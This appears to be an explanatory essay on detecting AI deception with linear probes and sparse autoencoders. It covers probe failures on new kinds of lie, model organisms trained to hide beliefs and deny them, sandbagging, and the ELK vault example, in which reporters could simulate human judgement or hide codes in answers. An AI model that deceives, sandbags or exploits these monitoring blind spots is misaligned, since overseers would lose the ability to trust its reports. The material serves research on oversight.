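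But the second number is larger than the first in both deceptive replies and smaller in both honest ones. Logistic regression with only a slight penalty on large weights gives a direction close to (−1, 1), which measures this difference. With $w = (-2, 2)$ and $b = 0$, both honest replies score −2, a 0.12 probability of being deceptive, and both deceptive replies score 2, a probability of 0.88.

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. The example has four such pairs. The difference of means ranks three correctly and ties on the fourth, so its AUROC is 0.875. Logistic regression ranks all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe with an AUROC well below 0.5 tends to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

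### Good rankings and missed lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe only on simple facts with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe still had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading, in which a model acting as a trader hides its use of confidential information. It also did well on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

But anyone who uses a probe to monitor an AI has to choose a threshold. If most of the AI's statements are honest, even a low false alarm rate will produce many false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

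If the care home's AI wrote 1,000 honest reports and 10 lies in a month, a probe with those rates would flag about 10 honest reports and 7 lies. The staff could check 17 reports by hand, so the probe would be useful, but it would still miss three lies, possibly the most important ones.

Other probes lose much more at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports tests on AI agents that use tools to carry out tasks. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive task records at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Gemini produced the records, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The probe therefore had access only to GLM's representation of Gemini's behaviour, not to anything Gemini computed but did not write down.

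### When the kind of lie changes

In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench to test whether lie detectors work on kinds of lie they were not trained on. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four openly available models, divided into seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026). Probes trained on instruction pairs performed close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold allowed them to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary answers as lies.

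Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried to find out why. They added 1,000 examples from another collection of honest and dishonest answers to the usual training data, and tested the resulting probes on four of the benchmark's datasets. They also estimated how well a probe could do if trained on the same kind of lie as the test. The table gives the AUROCs for their logistic-regression probes about two-thirds of the way through the layers of the model Mistral Small.

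| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison is not exact, because the probes in the last column used activations taken after a follow-up question that asked the model whether its last response was deceptive. Still, they show that Mistral's activations contain a lot of information that separates lies from honest replies, so the probes trained on other lies were using the wrong directions.

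Choosing a different layer did not solve the problem. Probing a fifth of the way through the network raised the AUROC to 0.64 for the multiple-choice lies but lowered it to 0.40 for the gender secret. More complicated probes did not consistently improve the results either.

Moustafa and colleagues then trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No single type was best overall, and a mixture of all three was not the best on any dataset. Training on omissions worked best for the denials of hazardous knowledge, which seems reasonable because both involve withholding something. The researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the exact rankings may not be reliable.

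### Lies that use the same words as the truth

The most revealing failure is on denials of hazardous knowledge, where a model says it does not know the answer to a dangerous question after showing that it does. The Liars' Bench probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a middle layer of the same model. It had an AUROC of 0.936, but flagged none of the 139 lies at the usual threshold.

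Even the high AUROC may have little to do with lying. Nearly all the lies denied knowing the answer, while most of the honest replies claimed to know it. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without access to the network.

Al Zami and colleagues had Llama play characters who pretend not to know things and characters who are honest about what they know, then built a probe from the difference between the two sets' average activations. The probe flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials of knowledge, and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. It had located something like "this reply says 'I don't know'" rather than deception.

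To remove the effect of wording, the researchers looked only at replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." There were 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The main directions from role-play scored AUROCs of about 0.72 on these replies, while the best of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.73. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so presumably many directions separated them partly by subject. An AUROC of 0.7 is therefore not good evidence here that a probe has found something, though it normally would be.

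The researchers did better with a direction based on what the model knows. They used 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and took the difference of means between the two sets. On the identical replies, this direction had an AUROC of 0.793, above the range of the random directions. It also worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, although that test included only 34 lies.

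This method locates a concept more carefully than collecting lies and honest statements and hoping they differ in only one respect. It is still not conclusive, because questions that nobody can answer may also differ from ordinary ones in subject and style.

### Many directions fit the same labels

Probes fail on new kinds of lie largely because the training labels do not determine a single direction. Suppose one number in the activations measures whether an answer is false, and another measures whether it disobeys an instruction. If every honest answer in the training data is true and obedient, and every lie is false and disobedient, then honest answers have activations (0, 0) and lies have activations (1, 1). A probe can separate the two groups using either number or both.

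The direction (1, 0) measures falsehood and (0, 1) measures disobedience, and each separates the examples perfectly. Nothing in the data favours one over the other, so both fitting methods would choose their sum, (1, 1). That probe gives the same score to a true answer that disobeys an instruction, at (0, 1), and a false answer that obeys one, at (1, 0).

A probe can go wrong in many more ways on a real network. Each activation vector in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers. With fewer training examples than that, a probe can almost always separate two groups perfectly, whatever the labels mean, and usually in many different ways.

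von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether earlier probes had learned to detect disobedience. They asked models simple questions and told them to put the answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer was "(13)", which broke the rule, and the incorrect answer was "[11]", which followed it. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful than the right ones. The exception failed another of the researchers' tests completely.

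They also tested whether probes measured how likely the model was to give an answer. Models trained to be helpful usually assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones, so a probe could learn likelihood instead of honesty. The researchers reversed this pattern by showing a model a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made the next wrong answer more likely than the right one. Some probes still identified the true answers, but a probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.399.

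To address this, the researchers changed the training data by telling the model to always give false answers and labelling each example by whether the answer was true. In these examples the true answer was both disobedient and unlikely, so neither obedience nor likelihood could stand in for truth. The new probe passed all their tests, which they expected because they had designed the training data to remove those confusions. It also did well when models played characters with false beliefs, with an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama.

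Nobody can be sure such a list of confusions is complete. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three tests designed to detect confusions, but had an AUROC of only 0.171 on the role-play test. Some other confusion caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues did not identify it.

A probe's performance also depends heavily on its training prompts. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a small Gemma model, varying the prompts that asked for honesty or deception, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular false facts.

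One of their examples suggests a less favourable interpretation. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about a software fault before two crashes. The usual instruction-pair probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. If so, it has partly learned to detect departures from the role, which resemble the disobedience that misled the other probes. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

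### Choosing better directions

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) studies whether a probe's training data already contains a direction that would work on other data. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm that it had not used insider information, 0.706 when the model reported on its trades, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

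They then broke the activations down into principal components, which are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. They kept the top 100 from the original scenarios and searched these for a small set on which a probe would transfer well. They used labelled examples from the new test to choose the components, but trained the probe only on the original scenarios. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC was 0.929 for the trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging.

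So the original data did contain directions that worked on the new lies, but choosing them was difficult. The components that the first probe relied on most did not transfer well, and neither did those that accounted for the most variation. The search required labelled examples of the new lies, but a deception monitor most needs to work on lies that nobody has labelled.

They found that written descriptions were a partial substitute. For each component, they gave a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest scores, and asked it to describe the difference and judge whether that difference would help detect deception elsewhere. A probe that used only the 19 most promising components scored 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Descriptions can therefore help choose between directions that fit the training labels equally well, although the improvement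 depends on the test.

### Whether deception is one thing in the model

A probe trained on one kind of lie may fail on another because it missed a direction that all the lies share, so the failure does not prove that "deception" is only a human label for many unrelated things inside the network. Even if a probe works on both kinds, the network may not represent deception as a single concept.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specific truth directions coexist. Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement often worked on others, such as facts about fictional worlds. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

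A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so some direction must separate truth from falsehood across the whole set. The researchers then removed such general directions from the activations and found others that worked on only one kind. They could also use the angle between two probes' directions to predict how well one probe would transfer to the data the other was trained on. These predictions were almost perfect when they gave more weight to directions in which the activations varied more.

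However, the joint probe had seen examples of every kind it was tested on. It may have combined several separate signals that covered the test, and it might not detect a new kind of lie. Al Zami and colleagues ran a more demanding test, leaving each of six datasets out of the training data in turn. A probe trained on the other five averaged 0.850 on the missing one, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. This suggests that different kinds of lie share something, though not enough for a reliable detector.

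The sycophancy result also depends on what counts as a lie. Ying and colleagues asked a model a science question, then asked it again with a note saying that the user was an expert and preferred a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. But people, at least, can defer to an expert sincerely. In some of the apparent failures, the model may no longer have treated its first answer as correct.

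Natarajan and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and separate signals. They trained probes with prompts for 16 types of deception. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies scored the same replies very similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. The counterfeiting probe behaved differently from all the others.

On real test data, the usual probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it performed. In a fairer test with artificial examples, the specialised probe beat the usual one for 12 of the 16 types. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and build probes for those. This is sensible for known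 dangers, but it can't cover forms of deception that an organisation has not thought of.

Training can also change how a model's different kinds of lies relate to one another, so whether deception is a single concept depends partly on the model and its stage of training. For Llama 70B, probes trained on other kinds of falsehood had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 afterwards.

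### Lies that come from training

Most of the lies in these studies came from prompts that told a model to lie or gave it a reason to. A model that learned during training to hide something is more worrying. Researchers study this case with model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular fault.

Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say something false may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words automatically. In either case, a detector that found no lie would be right. The researchers examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the claims they denied.

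The researchers therefore trained 13 new models that reason in writing before they answer. One had a hidden belief that the user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. When the user asked whether it knew their gender, it wrote in its private reasoning that it did, then denied it in its answer. Because the belief affected unrelated tasks, the researchers had better grounds for calling the denial a lie.

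The two kinds of probe and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies produced by prompts, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the model organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

A language model that read the private reasoning did much better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models that stated their beliefs there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other tools in an audit. Using a located concept as an AI's goal would require more reliability than that, because the AI would act on every error.

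### Sparse autoencoders

All of these probes depend on people to choose the concept and label examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not, so they could in principle reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the basic design, the encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, one for each feature:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

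ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from this list:

$$\hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ that the decoder adds. The SAE learns all the weights together by minimising

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

over a large number of activations. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the largest values in $z$.

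Suppose $h$ is (3, 4) and the SAE has features pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct $h$ exactly with 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, for a total activation of 7, or with 5 units of the third feature alone, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The penalty is smaller for a total of 5 than for 7, so training favours the single feature.

SAE features often correspond to recognisable patterns because giving a frequent combination of activations its own feature lowers the training loss. But the loss has no term for human concepts. A rare concept contributes little to the average error, so the SAE may not learn a feature for it even if people care about it a great deal. The network may still represent harm, for example, even if the SAE has no feature for it.

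### What sparse autoencoders have added

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which raised hopes for SAEs. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet and found features that responded to deception, among many other subjects. They also warned that a model can represent the concept of lying, or be capable of lying, without lying. A feature that responds to descriptions of deceit is therefore evidence that the model represents deceit, but not that it is deceiving anyone.

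One way to test whether features are useful is to build probes from them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built such probes for 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and telling whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they selected the features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. If the features matched real concepts, these probes should have needed fewer examples and been less easily misled.

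To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each task, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the results. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no overall improvement when examples were scarce or one group was much larger than the other. In a direct comparison, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language.

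Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025. It found that probes built from SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, so it reduced its work on SAEs.

Moustafa and colleagues compared deception probes on ordinary activations with probes on SAE features from the same layer of Gemma 2 27B. Both logistic-regression probes had an AUROC of 0.67 on lies about the model itself. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the AUROC was 0.35 for ordinary activations and 0.31 for SAE features. Neither type of probe worked well, so the experiment is weak evidence about which would be better with good training data. But it doesn't support the hope that an SAE would separate deception cleanly from everything that resembles it.

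These studies test SAEs on a task that probes already do well, detecting concepts that people have defined and labelled. The case for using SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. Even then, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could provide many of the same insights, such as which examples in a dataset contain errors. They did not rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks.

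### A feature's name is a hypothesis

Researchers usually name a feature by finding what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. For example, a language model used by Kantamneni and colleagues described feature 12,274 of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B as mentions of living rooms.

The researchers studied a task in which a probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The eight features that best distinguished the training examples included the living-room feature and feature 51,330, which the language model described as objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Feature 51,330 presumably reflected an accident of the training sentences. When the researchers kept only the living-room feature, the probe did slightly better on sentences in other languages, and its AUROC rose by 0.024. Names can therefore help people notice and remove a misleading part of a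 probe, which is difficult with an unlabelled list of thousands of numbers.

But the names can be wrong. Yoo and Skapars used the same method to describe their principal components. The language model described one component as a contrast between talk of medical leave and project updates, and gave it a low score for detecting deception elsewhere. Yet the search with labelled examples selected this component for both the trading reports and sandbagging. Either the description missed what the component measured, or the component helped for some reason unrelated to deception. They did not test the effect of removing any component from the running model, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

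A name based on the strongest examples may also fail to describe the weaker ones, and it can only reflect differences that appear in the texts someone examined. A model's use of the word "lack" for terse answers shows that a description can sound wrong to people and still predict what the model does. A description that sounds right but fails to predict what the model does is more dangerous, because people have little reason to question it.

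Suppose researchers examine the care home's AI, find a feature that responds to reports of falls, overdoses and neglect, and call it "harm to residents". The names "events that staff record as incidents" and "things that relatives complain about" would also fit the same texts. To choose between these names, the researchers would need cases where a resident was harmed and nobody recorded it, and they would need another way to know about the harm.

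## Why a located feature may track human judgement instead of fact

The care home's staff most need a feature for harm to be right when their own records are wrong, for example when a resident was harmed and nobody found out. They are also likely to mislabel those cases. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued that careful labelling may not solve this problem, because ordinary training gives no reason to prefer the feature that follows the facts. Researchers usually call the problem ELK.

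### The vault and the camera

In one example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. It uses the vault's many devices in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow, and the owner can see the room only through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

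A plan that stops a thief leads to footage of a diamond on its pedestal, and so does a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or makes the camera show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The owner cannot tell these plans apart by watching the footage. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a capable AI finds ways around them.

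The predictor, however, has information that the owner lacks. To predict correctly that the footage will still show a diamond after a theft, it has to take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones. A probe is a very simple reporter that answers a single question.

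### Two reporters that give the same answers

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with networks of linked variables, but the variables differ. The person may have a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor may have one for what is at each point in space.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, calculates the person's variables from the predictor's. It finds the diamond's position in the predictor's model and checks whether that position is inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a robber has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone,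 while the human simulator answers that it is safe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses this distinction.

If the people who label the training data never make a mistake, both reporters give the right answer every time, so training doesn't favor either one. If the labelers do make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the direct translator, whose correct answer is counted as an error.

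### A thousand labelled cases

The same thing can happen to a probe in the care home. Suppose the staff label 1,000 past cases by whether they think a resident came to harm. They are right about 980. In 15 cases a resident came to harm and the staff did not notice, and in 5 they mistook a harmless mark for an injury. Suppose also that the AI's activations contain one direction for whether a resident came to harm and another for whether the staff would think so.

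| Cases | Number | Label | "Harm" direction matches label | "Staff would call this harm" direction matches label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are right | 980 | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Harm that staff missed | 15 | No harm | No | Yes |
| False alarms | 5 | Harm | No | Yes |

The direction for harm scores 98% and the direction for staff judgement scores 100%, so researchers who chose the more accurate direction would wrongly choose the one for staff judgement. Collecting 100,000 labels in the same way would not help, because the gap would stay at about two percentage points and the researchers would only become more confident in their choice.

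Fitting a probe gives the same result. Each case can be written as a pair of numbers, the first for harm and the second for staff judgement. Harm that the staff missed is (1, 0) with the label "no harm", and a false alarm is (0, 1) with the label "harm". The second number alone separates the labels perfectly, so logistic regression with a slight penalty on large weights puts almost all the weight on it.

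The staff could instead keep only the cases they can check, such as those in which a doctor examined the resident. Suppose this leaves 700 cases, all correctly labelled. Every case of harm is now (1, 1) and every other case is (0, 0). As with falsehood and disobedience, both directions score 100% and the difference of means gives them equal weight. If the threshold is halfway between the two groups, unnoticed harm and false alarms both fall exactly on it.

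Even this undecided result depends on both numbers having the same scale. If the network represents staff judgement more strongly, with a 3 in place of the 1, the difference of means becomes (1, 3). A case of obvious harm then scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, a case without harm scores 0, and the threshold is 5. Unnoticed harm scores 1, so the probe reports no harm, while a false alarm scores 9, so the probe reports harm. The outcome depends on how strongly the network happens to represent each quantity, regardless of which one is the fact.

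A linear probe has one advantage over the reporters in the ELK report, which is that it is too simple to compute what a person would conclude. It can therefore follow human judgement only if the network has already computed something close to that judgement, but many networks probably have. A language model learns to predict what people write, and an AI rewarded for satisfying the staff benefits from predicting what will satisfy them.

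### Labels from people who know more

Researchers could also get labels from someone who knows what happened. In the vault example, a trusted person could choose the actions, try to fool other people who watch the footage, and then label the result. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. For example, the person might exploit one of a hundred software faults in the camera, and observers might miss it because they thought of only three others.

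But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for all hundred faults. It would do as well as the direct translator in training, and would fail only when the AI tampered in a way that nobody understands, such as by using unknown physics. AI assistants could teach people more physics, so that they would understand more methods of tampering. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may take fewer resources than anything resembling science to acquire some knowledge. A future network might predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the resources needed for one that could explain it.

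That possibility matters much less for a care home than for a superhuman AI, because any nurse would recognise most of the home's hidden harm if she saw it. Surprise medical examinations would supply labels for many of the 15 cases that the staff missed, and a direction that tracks staff judgement would fit those labels poorly. The method fails for harm that the examinations also miss.

### Reasons to expect the truth to win

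The AI often does have a direction for the fact, because it needs the fact to make its own predictions, but knowing that this direction exists does not identify it. In the example of the 1,000 cases, both directions existed and the labels fit the wrong one better.

An AI also needs a fact only if the fact makes a difference to something it predicts. In one of the ELK report's examples, a robber rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will find out. The footage will look the same with or without the theft, so an AI that predicts only footage wouldn't need to track whether the diamond was stolen. An AI in a care home may have more reason to track harm that nobody notices, because such harm has other effects, as when an undiagnosed fracture keeps a resident from walking to breakfast.

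Christiano and colleagues also use the robber to criticise a different proposal, favouring reporters that rely on early steps in the predictor's computation. An AI would normally work out what happens in the room before it works out what the camera shows, so an early reading should be closer to the facts. But once the robber has rigged the camera, people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, while the theft is still undecided. So reading from an earlier layer does not guarantee that a probe has found the fact.

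A preference for simplicity may not favour a translator over a human simulator. The simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the AI's terms. But the translator grows with the AI, whereas the simulator's size depends only on people. If the AI represents a room as physical fields, a rule for counting the people in it could be longer than a description of how a person would count them. For linear probes, this kind of simplicity doesn't distinguish the two options, because a direction for harm and a direction for staff judgement have the same number of weights.

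Limiting computation is more promising. The simulator has to reason from the evidence from scratch, while the translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached. This advantage disappears if the predictor is so large that looking up an answer means combining a huge number of variables, and the human reasoning needed for the training cases is fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen set of hard cases could make simulation too slow. The limit would not help if a network has already computed what people will think, since a probe can read that as quickly as the fact.

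### Consistency and its imitations

Truth has a structure that could help to identify it. If a resident came to harm, the statement that she did not must be false, so the probabilities that a reporter gives to the two statements should add up to 1:

$$p(\text{harm}) + p(\text{no harm}) = 1$$

Checking that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 doesn't require knowing which is true. But the probabilities that a sensible member of staff would assign also add up to 1. If she thinks, based on the reports, that there is a 10% chance that harm occurred, she thinks there is a 90% chance that it didn't. A direction in the model's activations that tracks her judgement therefore passes the test in every case, including the ones she gets wrong.

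More demanding checks compare a reporter's answers to different questions. Suppose two plans for the vault are nearly the same, but tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first plan looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues argue that a bad reporter could also simulate people who apply this check and give answers that would look consistent to them. They consider this argument far from conclusive, since giving consistent false answers across many cases might take more computation than telling the truth.

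The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe the main kinds, with a counterexample to each. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied with what happened in the world, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers among the stories that fit the footage. Other proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI with a task. A reporter could provide that help by hiding a code in its answers to questions that people cannot check.

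One proposal was to penalise sudden changes in the answer, which might favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answer barely changes from one attempt to the next, whereas the human simulator's suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would fail if similar activations can stand for very different situations. For example, a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

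All of these counterexamples come from a deliberately strict method. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe any plausible network in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Their argument therefore shows that nobody can yet guarantee that a probe tracks fact, but whether most probes in existing networks follow human judgement instead is a question for experiments.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that no training strategy that is indifferent between all robustly capable AIs can guarantee an honest one, even if people evaluate every answer correctly during training. The proof assumes that the developers and the AI use the same variables, so the difficulty remains even when their concepts match. It does not rule out strategies that favour some capable AIs over others, for example because of how they work internally.

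### Dictionaries that make every answer true

A reporter that always translates can still use the wrong dictionary, meaning the wrong assignment of words to parts of the network. If human answers are the only check on the dictionary, training will favour whichever one makes the most of those answers true. For example, "The diamond is in the vault" would count as true during a theft if "diamond" referred to the AI's variable for the picture in front of the camera.

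In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which says what its words refer to. Critics of the ELK approach point out that anyone free to choose the interpretation can make a great many sentences true in this sense, which logicians call model-theoretic truth. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not", is true under some interpretation. A powerful reporter could work out what people would say and then choose an interpretation of the network that makes their statements true.

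A linear probe can't do this for each case separately, because its direction is fixed. But a network contains so many quantities that some will fit a small set of labels by accident. Suppose it has a million yes-or-no quantities unrelated to harm, each equally likely to be yes or no. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels, so about 1,000 will match all ten. With 30 labels, probably none will. Adding labels therefore rules out accidental matches, but it doesn't rule out a quantity that tracks staff judgement, because that match isn't accidental.

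The critics conclude that a dictionary must also fit how the network uses each quantity. They suggest training reporters on the conclusions of interpretability experts who have studied a network's internals, and tracking each concept from when it first appears in training. They add that a faithful translator reports what the AI believes, which may be false. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), for example, researchers implanted false claims in a model, and truth probes classified those claims as true.

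### How far a safe method could go

Another argument assumes a general solution exists: a method that, given any finite set of easy cases, finds a reporter that never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the set. People could then add the new case to the easy ones and run the method again. If a suitable predictor were always available, they could repeat this until they had answered every case.

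Some of those cases would be so strange that people have not decided how their concepts apply to them. For example, an operation might turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work perfectly, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth, so it is unclear whether the dog would count as healthy. Rotating the dog, by contrast, would be harmless, and a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To treat all these cases correctly, a method would seem to need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, but its training data contained only answers to simple factual questions.

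This argument is informal and has weak points. It assumes that every new answer is certain. If each answer had an independent 99% chance of being right, the first 100 would all be right with a probability of about 37%. The process might also add ever smaller groups of cases and never reach the strange ones. A reporter could also answer "unclear" when a concept does not apply. That would be enough for an AI that chose only plans with a clear "yes".

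Still, the argument is right that answers to easy cases are compatible with more than one way of extending a concept, so something other than the labels has to select one. If diamonds are a natural category, the structure of the world may mostly determine which one is selected. It is likely to matter less for a concept such as health or harm, whose boundary depends partly on what people care about.

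### What a direction represents

A good fit with labels is not enough to establish what a direction represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content, as the philosophy of cognitive science does. The vehicle is the part of the network that does the representing, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as harm. Finding the vehicle does not show what its content is.

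On one long-standing theory, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this theory to explain why probes seem relevant to what a model represents. In one of its examples, researchers read the contents of each square on an Othello board from the activations of a model of the game, with an error rate of 1.7%. But if harm and staff judgement agree in 98% of cases, a direction that carries information about one also carries information about the other, so information alone can't show which of them the direction represents.

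The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that a representation must also play a part in how the model performs its task, and must be capable of error. When a resident of the care home comes to harm unnoticed and the direction gives a low reading, that reading is wrong if the direction represents harm but correct if it represents what the staff would say. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures.

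Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that apply when a model marks statements as true or false and uses those marks to determine what it writes. The more fully a representation meets each criterion, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

1. *Accuracy.* The representation should be right about things the model can be expected to know. A model's true beliefs are supposed to explain its success, so a representation that is usually wrong would be a poor candidate. Testers can check accuracy only on settled questions whose answers they know themselves. On such questions, "true" coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners" and with "accepted by the scientific community".

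2. *Coherence.* The representation should obey logic and survive rephrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work for combinations of statements joined by "and" or "not". Herrmann and Levinstein agree that coherence alone is too weak, because what most Westerners believe can be coherent too.

3. *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers and people. Otherwise nobody could rely on it for a subject on which they had no labels. They describe this as a practical requirement, since a model could keep track of the truth in a piecemeal way that people found hard to read.

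4. *Use.* The model should rely on the representation, as people rely on beliefs, when it works out what to write. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, they have some evidence of use.

A direction that tracks staff judgement could do well on the first three criteria, because it is accurate in 98% of cases, coherent if the staff are coherent, and uniform if they use the same standards throughout the home. Similar doubts apply to probes for truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

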